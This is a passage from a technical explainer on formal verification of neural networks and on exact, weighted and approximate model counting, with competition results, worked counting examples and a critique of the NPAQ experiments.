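The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" with a violation, or "unknown". The method is sound because the bounds never exceed the true minimum, but whether it is complete depends on how it splits. Suppose the constant is 0 and the specification requires y ≥ 0. The specification holds because the minimum of y is exactly 0. For a box where both inputs run from 0 to s, the lower bound is −s/2, which approaches 0 as the box shrinks but never reaches it, so splitting boxes would go on forever. Splitting the neuron settles the question in two cases. Marzari and colleagues accordingly mark α,β-CROWN as complete only with the qualification that, for some of the methods they list, completeness requires exhaustive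 branching or a linear programming solver.

The α in the tool's name refers to a step that tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, and the β to a way of including neuron splits in the bound calculation. Much of the tool's speed comes from running the bound calculations on graphics processors, which handle them well. Li and colleagues report that one such processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once. They argue that SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale worse because these solvers make little use of such parallelism.

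NeuralSAT combines bounds with clause learning. It treats "this neuron is active" as a Boolean variable and guesses values as a SAT solver would. A second component checks whether a violation is still possible under these guesses. If none is possible, the tool learns a clause that forbids that combination of neuron states, which may save it from repeating work elsewhere in the search.

### Why finding one violation can be quick

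One violation is enough to end an existence check, so some tools look for one before they attempt a proof. NNV, for instance, first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and computes guaranteed output ranges only if none of them is a violation. A safe controller has no violations, so the verifier has to cover the entire precondition, but it can do so in large pieces.

The synthetic benchmark SAT ReLU shows how much harder it can be to prove that no violation exists than to find one. Each of its ReLU networks is built from a random Boolean formula in CNF, with up to 100 variables, and can produce a certain output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the 2025 competition, PyRAT found the violation in all 50 satisfiable instances but proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. nnenum solved 35 satisfiable instances and 9 unsatisfiable ones. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA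 solved all 100, so not every verifier has this gap at this size. Because Boolean formulas can be turned into ReLU networks this way, a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast solver for every Boolean formula, so no one should expect such a verifier.

A counter can't stop at the first violation, as a verifier can. Like a verifier, it can discard a box that contains no violations, and it can count a box that contains only violations in one step. But it also has to resolve every box that contains both violating and non-violating inputs. Several counting methods for real-valued networks do this by calling a verifier repeatedly.

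### What verifiers can handle now

Reluplex became known through a benchmark of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Kaulen and colleagues list times between 6 and 9 seconds for α,β-CROWN on most instances, of which about 6 seconds appear to be start-up time. nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor, usually needed less than 3 seconds but took about a minute on a few instances.

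In the main track of that competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%, close to the 94% it reached on the larger 2026 set. However, 1,080 of the 2025 instances came from one benchmark of small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The tool settled all of these and 92% of the rest. Results for individual benchmarks, including some from a separate extended track, show more clearly which networks verifiers can handle.

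| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Share that α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | controller for aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| cersyve | safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
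| TinyImageNet | image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| ViT | image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

The networks in the four control benchmarks have at most six inputs, and the best tool settled every instance. Other tools did less well. On cersyve, where each network also contains the dynamics of the controlled system, NeuralSAT settled 10 of the 12 instances and PyRAT settled 8.

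The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. The ViT networks are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN could not resolve more than a third of their instances. The choice of instances also affects difficulty, because the ViT and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude cases that a basic version of the method could already prove.

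The number of neurons that can be in either case within the box matters more. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows this by rewriting networks from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, so they compute the same function but fewer neurons stay in one case. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the instances and nnenum settled 10.9%.

Binarized networks were hard for these general-purpose tools. The competition included one such benchmark, for traffic sign recognition, and only α,β-CROWN scored on it. The tool found violations in 43 of the 45 instances and could not resolve the other two.

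### Wrong answers

Most tools in the competition are sound in theory, but the organizers still recorded wrong answers, and the number depended on how they checked the claimed violations. Rounding differs between processors, so an input can violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting a violation if it missed the limit by at most 10⁻⁶.

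| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These numbers also include reported violations for which the tool supplied no valid input. Most of these come from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and whose developer describes its "unsatisfiable" verdicts as unsound.

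The other tools' errors are more worrying. Each of the 50 instances in the SoundnessBench benchmark contains a violation that the designers made hard to find. NeuralSAT declared 12 of these instances free of violations, and CORA declared 18. Scoring with no tolerance counted these answers as correct. Scoring with the small tolerance counted all 30 as errors, which explains the whole increase in errors for both tools.

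On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proving 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found violations in 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV still came first on this benchmark under the strict scoring, but with the tolerance it lost points for exactly 19 answers. The cause may be one of NNV's methods, intended for larger networks, which its developers say offers only probabilistic guarantees.

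There are probably more errors than those recorded. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false claim of safety is discovered only if another tool finds a violation. The clean record of α,β-CROWN is encouraging, but its own team designed SoundnessBench, and nnenum was not evaluated on that benchmark.

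## Exact counting and weighted counting

A SAT solver can count models crudely by finding one, adding a clause that forbids it, and searching again until none is left. This takes one search per model, so if a controller has 100 input bits and only one input in a billion is a violation, the solver would have to run about 10²¹ times. Exact model counters avoid this by working out how many models whole parts of the formula have, without listing them.

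### Splitting, multiplying and caching

An exact counter combines three rules:

- Split on a variable: count the models in which it is 1 and those in which it is 0, and add the two numbers.
- Multiply components: if the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, count each group separately and multiply the results.
- Cache: store the count of each component, and look it up if the same component appears again.

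The following formula has five variables and so 32 possible assignments:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) ∧ (a ∨ c ∨ e)

Suppose the counter splits on e. If e = 1, the clause a ∨ c ∨ e is true and can be removed. The other two clauses share no variables, so they are separate components. Each has three models, because only one of its four assignments makes it false, so this branch has 3 × 3 = 9 models. The counter stores both component counts.

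If e = 0, the long clause shrinks to a ∨ c and connects the other two, so the counter splits again, this time on a. If a = 1, only c ∨ d remains and b can take either value. The cache already holds the count of 3 for c ∨ d, so this case has 2 × 3 = 6 models. If a = 0, then b and c must both be 1 and d is free, which gives 2 models. The total is 9 + 6 + 2 = 17.

The two short clauses alone allow 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 assignments. Exactly one of these (a = c = e = 0 and b = d = 1) makes the long clause false, which leaves 17 that satisfy all three clauses.

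The cache saved very little work here, but in a large formula a component can have hundreds of variables and reappear in thousands of branches. Meel (2017), in *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, traces the method back to programs that extended the backtracking search of early SAT solvers. Later counters such as Cachet and sharpSAT added component caching and clause learning. Clause learning is safe for counting because learned clauses never remove a model.

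For a projected count, a counter can't split on any variable it likes and add the results. In the earlier encoding of (a ∧ b) ∨ c, splitting on the helper t this way would count a = b = c = 1 twice. The counter has to split on the inputs first and use the helpers only to check whether a model still exists, so it has less freedom to choose the variables that would break the formula into components.

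### Giving each input its own probability

For a weighted count, each literal gets a weight: w(x) for the variable x and w(¬x) for its negation. The weight of a model is the product of the weights of its true literals, and the weighted model count adds these products up:

W(F) = Σ (over models m of F) Π (over literals l true in m) w(l)

If every weight is 1, W(F) is the ordinary model count. If the variables are independent, w(x) is the probability that x = 1, and w(¬x) is the probability that x = 0, then W(F) is the probability that a random input satisfies F.

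For the alert controller, suppose each detector confirms with probability 0.9 and an intruder is in range with probability 0.01. Controller A's only violation is x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, and its weight is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The precondition x3 = 1 has weight 0.01. Dividing the weight of controller A's violations by 0.01 gives a missed-alert rate of 1% when an intruder is in range, compared with an unweighted violation rate of 25%. Controller B misses every intruder that the x1 detector fails to confirm, so its violations weigh 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and its missed-alert rate is 10%. B's rate is ten times A's with these weights, but only twice A's in the unweighted count.

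### Inputs that fail together

Controller A's 1% missed-alert rate depends on the detectors failing independently. If they instead share a power supply and always fail together, each still confirms with probability 0.9, but the chance that both are silent is 0.1 instead of 0.1 × 0.1. Controller A's violation then has weight 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and its missed-alert rate rises to 10%.

No choice of literal weights for x1 and x2 can describe these detectors. Write w(0,0) for the product of the two weights when both variables are 0, and so on. Then

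w(0,0) × w(1,1) = w(0,1) × w(1,0)

because both sides multiply the same four literal weights. For detectors that always agree, the left side should be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the right side should be 0.

The problem can also arise within one sensor. Suppose a two-bit distance reading takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Each bit is then 1 with probability 0.5, but if the bits were independent, each value would have probability 0.25.

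A Bayesian network can describe such dependencies. It is a graph in which arrows point to each variable from the variables it depends on, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those variables' values. Shaw and Meel (2024), in *Model Counting in the Wild*, credit Sang, Beame and Kautz with encoding inference in these networks as model counting in 2005.

One such encoding adds a new variable for each row of a table. If x2 depends on x1, its table has two rows. Let r1 stand for the row x1 = 1 and r0 for the row x1 = 0, and add

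x1 ⇒ (x2 ⇔ r1)

¬x1 ⇒ (x2 ⇔ r0)

These become four clauses. The weight of r1 is the probability that x2 = 1 if x1 = 1, and the weight of r0 is the probability that x2 = 1 if x1 = 0. The weight of each negation is 1 minus the weight of its variable. Both literals of x2 get weight 1, because r1 and r0 already account for its probability. In any model, only one of the two rows applies, so the variable for the other row is free. Its two weights add up to 1, so it does not change the weighted count.

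Controller A misses an alert when x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, which requires r0 = 0. Its missed-alert rate is therefore 0.1 × (1 − w(r0)). In every row of the following table, each detector alone confirms 90% of the time.

| How the detectors fail | w(r0) | w(r1) | Controller A misses | Controller B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% | 10% |
| Partly together | 0.5 | 0.944 | 5% | 10% |
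| Always together | 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the detectors always fail together, controller A is no safer than controller B, because the second detector adds no information. An engineer who measured each detector separately could not tell which row applies.

The encoding is exact, but a variable that depends on k others needs 2ᵏ table rows, and each row needs a probability. Joint failures are usually rare, so there may be little data for estimating their probabilities. The weighted count can then be exact for the given probabilities and still be a poor estimate of how often the controller fails in service.

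### Compiling the formula once

An engineer unsure about the detectors would want to recompute the rate for many different weights. The search itself does not depend on the weights, so it makes sense to run it once and save the result. A knowledge compiler does this by rewriting the formula into a form on which counting is easy. For the five-variable formula, recording the steps of the search gives

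[e ∧ (a ∨ (¬a ∧ b)) ∧ (c ∨ (¬c ∧ d))] ∨ [¬e ∧ ((a ∧ (c ∨ (¬c ∧ d))) ∨ (¬a ∧ b ∧ c))]

This is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF), which has three properties:

- "Not" applies only to single variables.
- The two sides of every "and" share no variables, so their weights can be multiplied.
- The two sides of every "or" have no model in common, so their weights can be added.

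To get the weighted count, replace each literal with its weight, each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition. If every variable is 1 with probability 0.9, then both a ∨ (¬a ∧ b) and c ∨ (¬c ∧ d) have the value 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the whole formula has the value

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.97929

The part c ∨ (¬c ∧ d) appears twice, but a compiler stores it once, just as the counter cached it.

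This calculation requires the two weights of each variable to add up to 1, so that a free variable contributes a factor of 1. For other weights, Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, describes dividing each variable's two weights by their sum, then multiplying the final result by all these sums. In an ordinary count, both weights are 1, so each becomes 0.5. The formula above then evaluates to 17/32, and multiplying by 2⁵ gives 17 again.

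Each new set of weights requires one pass through the compiled formula, and the number of operations is proportional to the compiled formula's size. Compilation is the difficult step. Bryant ran the compiler D4 on 200 formulas from the 2024 Model Counting Competition, and it finished 100 of them within an hour each. Compiling these 100 took 3.8 hours in total. He then evaluated each with 25 sets of weights, which took 13.1 hours in total with his fastest method. Recompiling each formula for every set of weights would have raised the combined time from 16.9 to 108.6 hours.

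The compiled formula can also serve as evidence that the count is right. Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche (2026), in *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms*, show that proofs written as annotated formulas of this type closely match how the best current counters work. They also show that a quite different proof format for counting becomes equivalent to this one after moderate changes.

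### Rounding errors in a weighted count

The arithmetic may be inexact even if the compiled formula is exact. Standard double-precision numbers range in size from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸. Smaller values underflow to zero, and larger values overflow to infinity.

Bryant combined his 100 compiled formulas with random nonnegative weights and evaluated 1,000 combinations in double precision. Of these runs, 628 failed, 419 by overflow and 209 by underflow. With the competition's weights, 45 of the 100 formulas failed, 40 of them by underflow. Underflow is the more dangerous failure in safety work because it gives a result of zero, which is also the correct result for a controller with no violations.

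Weighted counting on a network formula can underflow even if no input is especially improbable. After the correction for sums, each helper variable has a weight of 0.5, and the product of 100,000 such weights is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³.

Bryant's remedy is to store a separate 64-bit exponent alongside each double-precision number. This took only 1.07 times as long as ordinary double precision, and all 1,000 runs succeeded.

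Rounding also reduces precision, but by surprisingly little if no weight is negative. Multiplying two rounded numbers adds their relative errors plus at most two units of rounding error. Adding them gives at most the larger of their relative errors plus one unit. Because the two sides of an "and" share no variables, the total error grows only with the number of variables n, even if the evaluation takes billions of operations. Bryant proves that the result has at least

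p log₁₀ 2 − log₁₀ n − log₁₀ 7

correct decimal digits, where p is the number of bits in the fraction. The proof covers compiled formulas in which every "or" comes from splitting on a variable, as in the example. Double precision has p = 53, so even a formula with 10 million variables keeps at least eight digits. That is far more than anyone needs for a failure rate whose input probabilities are themselves estimates.

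Computing with exact fractions of whole numbers avoids rounding, but it took about 90 times as long on average as the extended format, and some runs ran out of memory. Exact fractions are mainly useful when some weights are negative, because subtracting nearly equal numbers can leave no correct digits. For those cases, Bryant first computes an interval certain to contain the answer, and uses exact fractions only if the interval is too wide. With a target of 30 digits, his combined method completed all 2,500 runs, including 1,500 with negative weights, in 13.1 hours. Exact fractions alone took 95.2 hours and failed on 50 runs. Probabilities are never negative, so computing a controller's failure rate normally requires only the extended format.

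### Decision diagrams and tree decompositions

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is another compiled form. Each internal node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. Following the edges that match a given input leads to an end node marked with the formula's value, 1 or 0. Identical parts of the diagram are stored only once, so it can be much smaller than a truth table.

The first neuron of controller A fires when x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, and its diagram needs only four test nodes. One tests x1, two test x2 (one for each value of x1), and one tests x3 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, since otherwise the outcome is already certain. More generally, a diagram for "at least k of n literals are true" needs at most about n × k nodes, because it only has to track how many literals have been true so far.

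PBCounter (Lai, Xu and Yin, 2023) builds diagrams directly from constraints of this kind, including those with unequal coefficients. Its diagrams can end in numbers other than 0 and 1, so they can store weights. The program multiplies the diagrams and sums out each variable as soon as no remaining constraint contains it. On three sets of benchmarks, it did better than counters that first had to translate the constraints into clauses. BDD4BNN uses BDDs to analyze binarized networks.

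Dynamic programming over a tree decomposition also removes variables early. It starts from a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. In the five-variable formula, a, c and e form a triangle, b is connected only to a, and d only to c.

A tree decomposition arranges overlapping groups of variables, called bags, in a tree. Every variable and every line must lie within at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. Here three bags in a row are enough:

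{a, b} — {a, c, e} — {c, d}

The count starts at the outer bags. There, b can take two values if a = 1 and one if a = 0. The same is true of c and d. The middle bag then combines these counts with the possible values of e.

| a | c | Values of e | Values of b | Values of d | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

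The total is again 17. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest value, across all its tree decompositions, of the largest bag's size minus one. Here it is 2. A bag of k + 1 variables needs a table with up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ rows, so the work grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the number of bags. Counting is therefore manageable for a formula with a million variables and a treewidth of 10.

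In *Parallel Weighted Model Counting with Tensor Networks*, Dudek and Vardi (2020) carry out this kind of calculation by multiplying multidimensional tables, which suits graphics processors. After preprocessing, their counter was the fastest on 11% of 1,914 benchmarks. Tree decompositions also help search-based counters such as SharpSAT-TD, which uses one to decide which variables to split on.

### Why dense layers are hard

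In a dense layer, every neuron reads every input. If a graph has a point for each input and each neuron, and a line from every input to every neuron, its treewidth is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. Encoding the neurons as clauses adds helper variables but cannot reduce the treewidth below this number, because merging each neuron's helpers into a single point restores the original graph, and merging connected points never increases treewidth. For 200 neurons that read the same 100 inputs, a table would need at least 2¹⁰¹ rows, more than the truth table for the inputs.

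Splitting the formula into components doesn't help much either, because after a counter has fixed 60 of the 100 inputs, the other 40 still connect all the neurons whose outputs are undecided. Caching rarely helps, because two branches leave the same formula only if they agree on the running total of every undecided neuron. Such agreement is common for a single neuron, which is why its decision diagram is small, but much less common for 200 neurons with different weights. Setting many weights to zero makes counting easier because it removes connections, which is one reason the sparse networks of Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues suit these tools better.

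Shaw and Meel measured how closely treewidth matches practical difficulty. They ran six counters on more than 2,000 formulas from different fields, with a limit of one hour per formula. The table below gives their results for D4, which both searches and compiles.

| Source of the formulas | Average treewidth | Formulas | D4 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reachability | 9 | 93 | 98% |
| Bayesian networks | 16 | 29 | 100% |
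| Industrial configuration | 18 | 128 | 98% |
| Linux configuration | 22 | 135 | 96% |
| Network reliability | 34 | 256 | 68% |
| Control improvisation | 35 | 33 | 94% |
| Cryptography | 41 | 411 | 30% |
| Software reliability | 55 | 123 | 58% |
| Information flow | 67 | 117 | 77% |
| Functional synthesis | 84 | 609 | 15% |
| Neural network verification | unknown | 417 | 40% |

D4 solved nearly all formulas with an average treewidth below 25, but above that the pattern is much less clear. The correlation between treewidth and running time ranged from 0.38 to 0.48 for the five exact counters. The program that estimates treewidth timed out on the neural network formulas.

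### Exact counters on network formulas

In 2020, exact counters could not solve most formulas that encode neural networks. *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (Dudek, Fried and Meel, 2020) used 1,056 formulas from Baluta and colleagues' binarized networks. Each had about 100,000 variables, of which at most 100 were inputs, so the counter had to project onto the inputs. The compilers c2d and D4 could not project efficiently and could not handle these formulas. The counter Ganak could project but solved none of them within the limit of eight hours per formula.

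They assigned weights to the individual input bits, which in most formulas were the pixels of a 10 × 10 image. Independent weights are useful for testing the tools but are an unrealistic model of the inputs, because neighboring pixels in real images tend to match. The formulas remained difficult even with this simplification.

Shaw and Meel's experiments with counters from the 2023 competition show considerable progress. The test set was 417 formulas from the same line of work, this time without weights. D4 solved 165, and GPMC, an exact counter designed for projection, solved 249 (60%). Ganak again solved none. The approximate counter ApproxMC solved 317, but GPMC was faster on about 200. GPMC is therefore worth trying for an exact count before settling for an estimate. Counters that work directly on the neurons' cardinality constraints may do better.

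*Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) presents Ganak2, a new version of Ganak. With a limit of one hour per formula, Ganak2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 formulas from past Model Counting Competitions, and the best earlier counter solved 1,032. The competition formulas come from many fields, so this result does not show how well Ganak2 would do on network formulas.

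Ganak guarantees an exact count only with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, so its guarantee is weaker than D4's. To save memory, it stores a short code for each cached component instead of the full clauses. Two different components can have the same code by chance, which would make Ganak reuse the wrong count. *GANAK* (Sharma, 2019) reports that the original version returned the exact count on every benchmark tested.

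Any counter can have programming errors, and no such limit covers them. Shaw and Meel assumed their counters were correct because they had consistently given correct results in competitions. But Fichte (2026), describing a research meeting on model counting, lists finding and avoiding bugs in counters as a recent area of progress, important for applications that need reliable and precise results. Approving a controller is such an application, because an undercount would make the controller look safer than it is.

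## Estimating the count with random hashing

Counting a network's violations exactly is often infeasible, but an engineer can still get an estimate with a guaranteed margin of error. ApproxMC, the approximate counter in Shaw and Meel's comparison, uses random constraints to select a small portion of the violations, lists that portion with a SAT solver, and scales up the count to estimate the total.

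The idea goes back to Larry Stockmeyer, who showed in 1983 that approximate counting needs only a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems. His procedure was too slow for practical use. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi published ApproxMC in 2013, and Meel reports that a second version, ApproxMC2, was 10 to 100 times faster.

### Adding constraints until few violations remain

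An XOR constraint fixes whether the number of true variables in a set is odd or even. For example, x1 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x6 = 1 holds when an odd number of these three variables are true. To draw a random XOR constraint, the counter includes each input variable with probability 1/2 and then picks 0 or 1 at random for the right-hand side. Each input satisfies this constraint with probability 1/2, so on average half of the violations remain, however they are spread over the input space.

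ApproxMC2 uses these constraints as follows:

1. List violations with a SAT solver. If they run out before a fixed threshold, return their exact number.
2. Otherwise, draw random XOR constraints and find the smallest number m of them that leaves fewer violations than the threshold.
3. List the remaining violations and multiply their number by 2ᵐ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new constraints, and return the median of the estimates.

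Suppose a controller has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 violations and the threshold is 73. Thirteen constraints leave about 128 violations, which is too many. Fourteen leave about 64. If the solver finds 61 in one round, that round's estimate is 61 × 2¹⁴ = 999,424, which is 4.7% too low.

Controller B shows why the first step is needed. Its two violations are (0,0,1) and (0,1,1). The constraint x2 = 0 keeps one of them and gives the correct estimate of 2. But x1 ⊕ x3 = 1 keeps both and gives 4, and x1 ⊕ x3 = 0 keeps neither and gives 0. Halving is unreliable with so few violations, so ApproxMC2 lists them instead. For a controller with no violations it returns exactly zero, and that result is as certain as the SAT solver's "unsatisfiable" result.

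### What the guarantee means

If N is the true count and c the estimate, ApproxMC2 guarantees that

Pr[N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N] ≥ 1 − δ

The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which put the estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. For the controller with 1,048,576 violations, that range is about 583,000 to 1,887,000. The 80% is a probability over the random choice of constraints, not over how often each input occurs in service.

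The user's choice of ε determines the threshold:

1 + 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)²

The threshold is 72.96 for ε = 0.8, so a round ends when at most 72 violations remain. For ε = 0.1, it is about 1,300, because a tighter estimate requires a larger sample of violations.

The number of rounds is 17 log₂(3/δ), rounded up, which gives 67 rounds for δ = 0.2 and 197 for δ = 0.001. Reducing the chance of a bad estimate from one in five to one in a thousand takes only about three times as many rounds, so an engineer who wants to use the estimate in a safety argument has little reason to accept the usual 80% confidence.

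### Why pairwise independence is enough

With m constraints, each violation remains with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the expected number left is N/2ᵐ. The estimate is useful only if the actual number left is usually close to N/2ᵐ, which depends on the variance of that number.

Two different violations differ in at least one bit. A random XOR constraint includes that bit with probability 1/2, so it has probability 1/2 of either keeping both violations or removing both. Knowing that one of them remains doesn't change the probability that the other does, a property called pairwise independence.

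The variance of a sum depends only on its individual terms and on pairs of terms. Pairwise independence therefore gives the same variance as complete independence:

N × (1/2ᵐ) × (1 − 1/2ᵐ)

This variance is always less than the expected number N/2ᵐ. In the example, the expected number is 64, so the standard deviation is below 8. The estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.8 only if the number left is below 35.6 or above 115.2, and so at least 28.4 away from 64. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most 64/28.4², or about 8%.

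Larger groups of inputs are not independent. If three of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 satisfy an XOR constraint, the fourth always does too. This does no harm, because the variance doesn't involve groups of four. For a controller with 100 input bits, an XOR constraint requires only 101 random bits, while complete independence would require a separate one for every input, or 2¹⁰⁰.

The 8% applies to a round with exactly 14 constraints. ApproxMC2 chooses the number of constraints based on how many violations they leave, so a complete proof also has to cover rounds that stop too early or too late. The median protects against occasional bad rounds, since it can be too high or too low only if at least half of the rounds are, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

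### How many SAT calls it takes

The first version of ApproxMC tried one constraint, then two, then three, and drew new constraints every time. With 100 input bits, one round could try 99 values of m, the number of constraints. ApproxMC2 draws all its constraints at the start of a round and uses the first m of them. Adding a constraint can then only remove violations, so the counter can search for the right m by repeated doubling and halving, which takes about seven steps for 100 bits. Each step needs at most 73 SAT calls at the usual settings, so 67 rounds take at most about 34,000 calls. In practice there are fewer, because each round starts from the m found in the previous round.

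Each SAT call can be slow. A random XOR over n variables contains about n/2 of them, and writing an XOR of 50 variables as clauses without auxiliary variables would take 2⁴⁹ clauses. ApproxMC therefore uses CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that handles XOR constraints directly. Drawing the XORs only over the network's inputs also makes them shorter. With 100 inputs among 100,000 variables, the average XOR shrinks from 50,000 variables to 50. Even so, Dudek and colleagues report that ApproxMC spends over 99% of its time in SAT calls and that solvers' behavior on formulas with XORs is still poorly understood.

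### Comparison with random testing

A much simpler way to estimate a violation rate is to run the network on random inputs and count the violations. This works badly when violations are rare. Meel, in *The Rise of Approximate Model Counting*, gives the example of a city of 364,000 people in which only five like coffee. A random sample of 50 people has about a 0.07% chance of including any of the five. The estimate is therefore almost always zero, and if the sample includes one of them, the estimate is 7,280.

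For a violation probability p, a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a random average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a sufficient number of samples:

3 ln(2/δ) / (ε²p)

With p = 10⁻⁹, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, this is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ samples. The estimate then lies between 0.2p and 1.8p at least 80% of the time. ApproxMC's guarantee has a stricter lower limit of p/1.8, or about 0.56p, and matching it takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ samples. A sample of 10⁹ would be too small, because a tester would have a 37% chance of seeing no violations.

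The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p, whereas ApproxMC gives the same guarantee however rare violations are. If a controller has 100 input bits and one input in 10⁹ is a violation, there are about 10²¹ violations, and ApproxMC needs about 64 constraints. If only one input in 10²⁰ is a violation, it needs about 28. ApproxMC's running time depends mainly on how hard the formula is for the SAT solver.

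Sampling is the better choice in many cases. If the violation rate p is 1%, about 1,800 samples give the same guarantee as ApproxMC without the need to build a formula. At p = 10⁻⁹, sampling needs 1.8 × 10¹⁰ samples, which take five hours on a computer that runs the network a million times a second, a realistic speed for a small binarized network. At p = 10⁻¹², the same computer would need about seven months. Sampling also works for networks that are too large to encode, because it only requires running them. When the inputs come from recorded flights or a good simulator, they already occur with realistic frequencies, including the dependencies between sensors that are hard to express as weights.

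Showing that the failure rate is below some limit takes fewer samples than estimating the rate. If about 3,000 random inputs produce no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A limit of 10⁻⁹ requires about three billion inputs.

### NPAQ's experiments

In 2019, Baluta and colleagues applied approximate counting to neural networks with a tool called NPAQ. It encodes a binarized network and a specification as a formula that preserves the projected count, then runs ApproxMC3, a later version of the counter, so the counter's guarantee also holds for the network. They trained 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and one to three hidden layers, and produced 1,056 formulas from them. NPAQ solved 1,025 of these, or 97.1%, within 24 hours each on a single processor core. Of the 31 formulas that timed out, 27 came from the largest type of network. The share of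 inputs being counted did not significantly affect the running time.

This was a considerable advance, because exact counters could not yet solve most of these formulas. Yang and colleagues' 2025 counter also certifies its estimates. NPAQ's networks classified handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, or predicted a person's income from 66 bits of census data, and none of them was a controller.

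For the robustness study, Baluta and colleagues took 30 digit images and counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels changed the network's answer. The table shows the average share of altered images that changed the answer.

| Neurons in hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 |
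| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 22 |

They conclude that the first network is the most robust and that the last is the least robust, despite its high accuracy. Their averages support this only for five flipped pixels, where 17 of the last network's 30 runs timed out. For up to four flipped pixels, the third network is the most robust and the second is the least.

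They also retrained the networks on altered images, a common defense, and found that 11 of 16 retrained networks were less robust than the originals. But the guarantee is too loose to establish this. If each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8, the guarantee alone can't establish which true count is larger unless one estimate is more than 1.8² = 3.24 times the other, and the largest ratio in this comparison is less than 1.9.

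These robustness counts didn't require a model counter. There are only 5,051 ways to flip at most two of 100 pixels and about 75 million ways to flip exactly five. A computer that can run the network a million times a second would check 75 million images in 75 seconds and get an exact count, although Baluta and colleagues describe such sets as too large to check one by one.

The fairness study involved up to 2⁶⁶ inputs, too many to list. It measured how often the predicted income changes when only one sensitive attribute of a person is changed. On average, changing marital status, gender or race altered the prediction for 19% of inputs. The direction of the change varied between networks. In the network with a single hidden layer, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In the largest network, the same change raised the predicted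 income for 5.8% of inputs and lowered it for 10.2%.

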